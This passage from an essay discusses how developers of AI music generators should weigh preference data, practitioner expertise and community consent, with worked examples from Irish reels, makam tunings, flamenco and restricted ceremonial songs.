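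Other people are affected without ever choosing to listen. Café staff hear the playlist all day, and musicians may lose work. Bao and colleagues count as legitimate stakeholders groups whose welfare, rights or domain authority, among other things, a decision materially affects. This would include many people who never open the app, but it doesn't follow that they should all vote on clips. A session musician's complaint is about income, and a preference pair can't record it. (The special claims of tradition bearers, the people whom a musical community recognises as competent to judge its music, also go beyond taste.)

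### Users, population or traditions

Changing whose preferences are counted can change the result even if the rule stays the same. Suppose the 60% and 40% in the tuning example are shares of the whole population, but 95% of the service's current users belong to the group that slightly prefers the Western tuning.

| Weighting | Mean for Western-tuned | Mean for makam-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| By current users (95:5) | **0.95** | 0.905 |
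| By population (60:40) | 0.60 | **0.94** |
| Equally by tradition (50:50) | 0.50 | **0.95** |

Weighting by users suits a decision that affects only current users, such as the order of songs in an existing playlist. Weighting by population is better for a default that is meant to attract new listeners or represent the public. It gives everyone equal weight, but a tradition with few listeners will still have almost no influence.

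Giving each tradition equal weight protects small traditions but treats individual listeners very unequally. If one tradition has 100 million listeners and another has 10,000, each listener in the smaller one counts 10,000 times as much as each listener in the larger one. This approach also requires deciding what counts as one tradition. If Turkish and Arab makam count separately, makam listeners get two shares instead of one.

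Giving each tradition equal weight makes more sense for dividing a research budget than for choosing a song. A developer who already has 100,000 independent judgements of pop gains almost nothing from another 1,000, because the margin of error on a share of choices stays at about 0.3 percentage points. If the developer has no data on soukous, the first 1,000 judgements would provide an estimate with a margin of about three points. Even someone who wanted to benefit as many listeners as possible might therefore spend much of the next budget on traditions with little data.

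### Rotating and random defaults

A service can vary its default instead of choosing the same one every time. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying an AI's answers could be fairer when any single answer would leave something out. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk, makes a moral case for randomness in algorithmic decisions. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. When only one person can have what they want, a lottery weighted by the strength of their claims gives everyone a chance.

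A lottery is a poor choice when almost everyone would be happy with the same option. In the tuning example, playing the Western version 60% of the time and the makam version 40% of the time gives the larger group an average of 0.96 and the smaller group 0.40. The overall mean is about 0.74, which is better than always playing the Western version but much worse than the 0.94 from always playing the makam version.

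If the tastes were directly opposed, with each group valuing its own version at 1 and the other at 0, there would be no such compromise. The same lottery would give the groups expected values of 0.6 and 0.4. The overall mean would be 0.52, a little below the 0.60 from always playing the majority's version, but the minority would get 0.4 instead of 0.

In a café that plays music all day, rotation is better than a lottery because it guarantees each group a turn. Random defaults suit a service whose new users each make only a few requests. They also let the company see how people respond to music it would never have played them under a fixed default.

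When someone listens alone, the service can often avoid the conflict by offering both versions. In the tuning example, every listener would then have a version worth 1.0 to them. The pair should include the makam version even if most users skip it, because new users can't show that they like something the service has never offered them.

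## Who may speak for a musical tradition?

Offering both tunings satisfies listeners who disagree about how a Turkish love song should sound, but not a makam teacher who thinks that people who know the music should decide what counts as makam, or that a company shouldn't imitate it at all. Such views have little effect on pooled judgements, because most people who hear a famous tradition are outsiders to it. If 1% of raters play flamenco and all of them choose clip A, while the other 99% choose clip B 55% of the time, B still gets 54% of the choices.

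Tradition bearers, such as the makam teacher, might claim more authority than their numbers give them. They might base this claim on their knowledge of the practice, their stake in its survival, or their rights over the material. People often treat these grounds as interchangeable, but they support different powers.

Walton's argument about categories suggests that people who know a musical tradition should have a say in whether a clip is a competent example of its kind. This knowledge doesn't give them the right to stop others from making, for example, bad flamenco, and outsiders can acquire it with enough years of practice.

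People can have a stake in a tradition without being good judges of its music. A wedding musician who loses bookings to generated music is harmed even if they can't tell a good generated tune from a bad one. That harm is a reason to include the musician in negotiations when a company sets its policy, and perhaps to give them a share of the income, though fans and students have stakes too.

Some communities restrict who may sing a song, who may hear it, or at what time of year, and their rights over the song can justify refusing to let a model imitate it. A more accurate imitation makes the violation worse, so hiring better raters would add to the harm. An elder can refuse permission without passing a listening test, and even an outsider who knows the song perfectly still needs permission. But most music carries no such restriction, and anyone may play a twelve-bar blues, for example.

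### Four musicians judge fifty reels

Bob Sturm, a researcher in Stockholm, has run the best-documented trial in which practitioners judge generated music. His yearly competition began with the double jig, an Irish dance tune in 6/8 time. Under the rules in the Joint Conference on AI Music Creativity's *AI Music Generation Challenge 2020* (2020), each system wrote 10,000 tunes, the organisers drew five at random, and two experts assessed each one. They rated melody, structure, playability on Irish instruments, memorability and interest, using questions Sturm had developed with one of the judges. Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2021), in *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2020*, include discussing the ethics of such research among the competition's aims. *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2021* describes the following year's competition, in which five professional musicians judged tunes for a Swedish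 dance, the slängpolska.

The 2022 round, described in *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2022* (Sturm, 2023), returned to Irish music and focused on the reel. Five systems each supplied 1,000 tunes. From each system, the judges received nine tunes chosen at random and one picked by the entrant, 50 in all, as notation and as synthesised piano recordings. Two of the four judges were Irish and two Swedish.

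Working alone, each judge first rejected any tune that was plagiarised or whose rhythm or mode was wrong for a reel. They scored the rest from 1 to 5 for structure and melody, comparing them with the 350 reels in Francis O'Neill's 1907 collection. They considered whether you could dance a reel to the tune and whether its melody had a connection to the slow airs that came before the dance music. The judges then talked for 57 minutes and agreed on prizes.

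The judges had already spent a combined 23 hours, about seven minutes each per tune, far longer than CMI-Pref's annotators usually listened to a clip.

All four judges agreed on the winner. Judge A gave it "a 5+" and had suspected plagiarism because it was so good. The judges agreed on little else. Judge C rejected eight tunes for their rhythm and one for its mode, while judge D rejected eight for rhythm and nine for mode. Judges A and B were more forgiving because they allowed for small corrections. One of the two tunes that shared second prize was judge B's favourite of the whole set, but judge C said it was "not a tune I would bother playing". Judge D had marked the other as undanceable, then changed their mind when Sturm replayed it without its opening notes, which the synthesiser had handled badly. Judge A's favourite also changed, and they answered "Well not today" when reminded of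 their earlier choice.

The discussion corrected at least one error, since judge D had been judging the synthesiser as much as the tune. Judges A and D also came round to judge B's favourite after hearing B praise it, and it is unclear from the record whether they had learned something or were deferring to B. A developer who wants both the judges' independent opinions and the corrections that come from discussion should keep the scores from before and after it.

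Entrants could also submit an artificial judge. Sturm measured how far its scores were from the nearest of the four human scores. This test is generous, because the more the humans disagree, the easier it is to land near one of them. For melody, the submitted judge was off by 0.45 points on average. A crude benchmark, which gave every tune it scored either a 1 or a 3 depending on its bar-line pattern, was off by 0.43.

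Another part of the competition, in which people and machines titled the tunes, drew on knowledge that isn't about sound. Sturm had named the winning tune after a winter in a certain Irish town, without knowing the town's reputation. A Swedish judge loved the title, but both Irish judges thought it would be an insult. They also rejected "The Changelings", because people in Ireland used to say that fairies had swapped healthy children for disabled ones. The Swedish judges knew how a reel should go but didn't know these associations. A service that writes lyrics and titles needs people with both kinds of knowledge.

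These systems wrote notation instead of audio and are now four years old, so their scores don't show how well a current generator would do. The method is still useful, partly because Sturm had his judges compare tunes with a particular book, so nobody had to decide what real Irish music is.

### Permission and the public domain

Sturm's work with Irish music was less welcome at first. He and his colleagues trained a model on tens of thousands of tunes that members of The Session, a website for Irish traditional music, had typed in. Sturm and Ben-Tal recall that they streamed more than 35,000 generated tunes online as a joke and announced the stream on the site's forum, where most replies were critical.

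*Beyond Diverse Datasets* (Huang, Holzapfel and colleagues, 2023), which Sturm co-wrote, takes the forum members' objections seriously. One member asked how the project would contribute to Irish traditional music. Another called it "reckless" to release 3,000 machine-made tunes, and a third suggested teaching the system to dance first. A handful of forum posts can't represent a worldwide community, and several other members posted comments that weren't negative. But Huang and colleagues concede the main point, that the research took its value from the community and mostly benefited the researchers.

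Huang and colleagues also reject the defence that old tunes are in the public domain. *TunesFormer* (2023), which describes another generator of Irish tunes, claims that the public-domain status of its 216,284 training tunes ensures ethical as well as legal use. The same project had thirteen Irish musicians compare real and generated melodies for authenticity. It therefore drew on musicians' knowledge but treated copyright law as settling any question about their interests. Huang and colleagues reply that members of the site typed in the tunes to keep a community of players going, and that a lawful use can still work against that purpose. Some of the tunes are under copyright anyway.

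The Session has since banned AI-generated tunes from its repository, according to *Parsing Musical Structure to Enable Meaningful Variations* (2025). The ban doesn't stop anyone from training AI on the tunes already there.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a flood of generated reels would threaten Irish music, which has state funding, busy summer schools and a practice of learning by ear. Paudie O'Connor, an accordionist who taught Sturm for 46 lessons and judged in the competition, told him he felt neither offended nor threatened. The argument is a good one for Irish music, but it wouldn't apply to a tradition with 30 elderly singers and no funding.

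### More data, same owners

In *Diversifying MIR*, the anthropologist Georgina Born (2020) examines music information research (MIR), the field that builds software to analyse music. She argues that the usual remedy for gaps in the recordings, collecting more, can change whose music the field studies without changing who works in it, what it assumes music to be, or whom it serves. She criticises a project on Central African music, for example, for checking whether existing beat-tracking software worked on it instead of asking what tools would suit the music.

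A company that collects preference data could make the same mistake. Suppose it adds 10,000 preference pairs of qawwali but keeps its 30-second clips, its rubric that rewards a "steady" rhythm, and sole control over what it releases. Qawwali singers would then have supplied labour without gaining any say. Huang and colleagues warn that consulting practitioners can become "participation-washing" if their input can't change the project.

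Born's main example comes from Aditi Deo's research in Rajasthan. A collective of young, high-caste men was recording Gavara-devi Gosayi, a blind, elderly, low-caste singer of songs devoted to the fifteenth-century poet Kabir. Her community associated Kabir with resistance to caste, while the collective's partners wanted to use the songs to promote secular nationalism. Gosayi preferred to sing outdoors for her usual audience, but the men recorded her in a cramped studio and overruled her on how the music should go.

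The result would look like a success for diversity in a catalogue. It might be a recording of a low-caste woman in her seventies or eighties, from a tradition with little audio online, but the file would not show who made the decisions. Some critics at a conference in Delhi went further and objected to any digital archiving of such music, arguing that it cuts songs off from the people and occasions they belong to. Without an archive, however, the singers' grandchildren would not have the recordings. A community could reasonably want an archive and still refuse to let anyone train a model on it.

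### Consent under the CARE principles

Indigenous organisations have thought carefully about who controls such material. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles for data about Indigenous peoples, their lands and their cultures. They complement the earlier FAIR principles, which are guidelines for making data easy to find and reuse but don't address who has power over it.

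| Principle | What it requires | In a preference dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The people whom the data concerns gain from it | Income for the community, or tools it wants, such as a searchable archive |
| Authority to control | They govern how others collect and use it | The community decides which songs, raters and uses to allow |
| Responsibility | Users of the data support the community's skills, languages and self-determination | The developer works in the community's language and reports back on results |
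| Ethics | The community's rights and wellbeing come first, including in future uses | The developer assesses possible harms before collection and again before any reuse |

A standard consent form covers the rater's own choices, but a rater can't sign away a song that belongs to a clan, so the developer needs the community's agreement as well as each rater's. The agreement should treat testing a generator, training a reward model and tuning a generator as separate uses. When a singer marks which of two imitations is closer to the real song, the developer can use the answer to improve the next imitation.

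The form should also let raters mark a pair "do not generate", because someone who thinks neither clip should exist can't convey that by choosing one of them. That answer should go to whoever sets the service's policy, not into the reward model.

Withdrawal is harder to arrange, because a developer can delete the preference pairs and retrain its models but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The community therefore has to decide whether to allow public release before it shares the data. It can also attach its conditions to the files, as the Passamaquoddy people of Maine have done with 1890 recordings in the Library of Congress, using labels to ask for attribution, for example, or to rule out commercial use.

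CARE works best where a people has its own institutions for making decisions. A developer can still apply CARE's principle of collective benefit to flamenco, but would struggle to say who has the authority to control the data, because flamenco has no council that could consent on its behalf.

### Disagreement inside a community

Even communities with clear leaders disagree about AI music. *What Young People In West Africa Think About AI-Generated Music* (Nelson C.J., 2026) reports that many young people there have passively accepted it, while artists and music executives warn about its effects on creativity, copyright and the future of African music. Passive acceptance is weak evidence of approval, since people may listen to whatever an app plays next.

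According to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), the Senegalese journalist Pape Samba Kane has complained that YouTube offers AI-generated hits first, whatever genre you ask for. This is his impression, not a measurement, but he is hardly hostile to AI, having co-written a book with Google's Gemini. The worry is whether human artists can still find an audience.

In *Could AI music help to solve a gap in culture?* (Refaei and Andrews, 2026), podcast hosts discuss an AI-generated song in Kurdish that was spreading on social media. The title's question is fair because Turkey restricted recordings and broadcasts in Kurdish for much of the twentieth century, and speakers of a language with a small music industry might welcome new songs from any source. But the shares don't show how many of the song's fans speak Kurdish, or what Kurdish singers think of it.

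Other objections concern who makes the music. *The AI Music 'Revolution' Is Getting Stranger by the Day* (Monaheng, 2026) reports concerns among artists and producers about "digital blackface", though some producers are finding new uses for the tools. White performers in minstrel shows wore blackface to caricature Black people, and critics now use "digital blackface" for people who adopt a Black persona online. With a music generator, someone can invent a Black soul singer without hiring, paying or answering to any Black musician. Few people would use the term if a Black producer in Johannesburg made the same clip, so raters who hear only the audio can't tell whether the objection applies.

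Practitioners' judgement still has value when they disagree, as doctors' does. The developer can report the range of opinion, as Sturm did, without giving any one musician a veto.

Choosing the representatives is harder. A ministry, academy or tourist board may favour older men from the capital, and Gosayi's experience shows how easily people with higher status can take over. Official bodies may also overlook emigrants. A rule that only musicians living in Ireland may speak for Irish music would have excluded half of Sturm's judges and the collection of tunes he used as his standard, which O'Neill compiled in Chicago. A developer can reduce the problem by taking nominations from several groups, paying people for their time, rotating the seats and publishing who is missing.

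With restricted songs, this fairer procedure can conflict with the community's own rules. If custom gives the decision to senior men, a company that insists on including young women overrides the authority it promised to respect. The company shouldn't try to settle that dispute. It can decline to generate the song while members disagree. If the refusal proves mistaken, a user has missed one clip and the company can easily reverse its decision, but it may never be able to undo a mistaken release.

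Written criteria can also hold a style to the conventions of the time when they were written. One of Sturm's judges disliked the second half of a reel partly because it sounded "modern", although judge A pointed out that some tunes from Donegal have similar features. The cajón, a box drum from Peru, entered flamenco only in the 1970s, through the guitarist Paco de Lucía, and would have counted as a fault under a rubric from 1960. Standards therefore need a date, a named source and a schedule for revision, and they should govern how a service labels a clip rather than what people may make.

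No single panel has authority over a fusion of flamenco and jazz. Flamenco singers can judge the singing and jazz players can judge the harmony, but neither group can require the music to follow only that group's tradition. However, if rights restrict the use of a melody, they still apply when someone adds a jazz accompaniment.

### Standards for a role

These problems suggest that some of the answers may need to come from something other than choices between clips. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences shouldn't be the target of alignment. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and the result varies with the situation, so a recorded choice is only evidence of what someone cares about. Raters also don't usually report what they want for themselves. When asked which reply is more helpful, for example, they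 apply a standard that suits the system's role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making that standard the explicit target and having everyone with a relevant interest negotiate it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy this, so a developer who counted preferences would allow it. The researchers suggest that copyright holders might get a veto instead, on the principle that respecting people means taking their ownership claims seriously. For judgements about harm, they would give more weight to those most directly affected, partly because those people tend to know more about it. These proposals match two of the grounds for practitioners' authority, since rights would support a veto and a stake in the outcome would support extra weight.

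Developers can still use reward models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept them for narrow tasks where people can easily trade one value against another, and choosing the more soothing of two lullabies is probably such a task.

A negotiated agreement may do little more than reflect who was stronger, since a streaming company can send lawyers and a village may have to send whoever is available. The parties may also fail to agree. And people could dispute whether a software company should be responsible for how its generator treats a tradition, since a guitar maker doesn't check whether customers play flamenco properly. The comparison is reasonable for a tool that a musician runs at home, but weaker for a service that composes the piece, sings it, labels it "flamenco" and recommends it to millions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect different systems to have different standards, so a practice tool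 for flamenco students could be stricter than an app for party songs.

### A flamenco and a ceremonial song

A standard for a general music service might start like this:

| | Flamenco | Restricted ceremonial song |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Singers, guitarists and dancers of several generations, including Romani musicians, with listeners and the developer | The community that holds the song, by its own procedure |
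| What experts judge | Whether a clip is a competent example of the form it names | Only what the community agrees to let them judge |
| What users judge | Which competent clip they enjoy more | Nothing, unless the community permits generation |
| Default response | Generate and label | Decline and explain |

Suppose a user asks for a soleá, one of flamenco's oldest forms. It has a cycle of twelve beats, usually accented on 3, 6, 8, 10 and 12. Practitioners can check whether the generator keeps the cycle and whether the singing suits the form. If the generator can't do both reliably, the service should call the result "flamenco-inspired" and say that it isn't a soleá. The service should also label every clip as AI-generated and decline to copy a living singer's voice without permission. Someone who asks for "relaxing flamenco guitar for dinner" wants a mood, so listeners' preferences can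 decide most things beyond these rules. A purist has grounds to object if the music is falsely labelled, but not just because they dislike it.

The service shouldn't refuse a prompt just because it asks for ceremonial music. Christmas carols and wedding marches are ceremonial, and their communities mostly want people to perform them. The service should decline when a prompt names a ceremony that its community restricts, or when the ceremony's status is unclear and nobody with authority has clarified it. It could point the user to recordings the community has chosen to share, or offer a solemn original piece that doesn't borrow the ceremony's name, language or melodies. A public list of restricted songs might reveal what the community wants to keep private, so the service may have to use broad categories instead.

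Sometimes the person asking will belong to the community and have every right to the song. A general service can't verify this, and asking for proof of ancestry would be intrusive. A system that the community runs under its own access rules would serve that person better.

Filters will also miss requests that describe the drums, language and singing style without naming the ceremony. Leaving restricted recordings out of the training corpus gives better protection, because tuning can't reward a song the generator can't produce.
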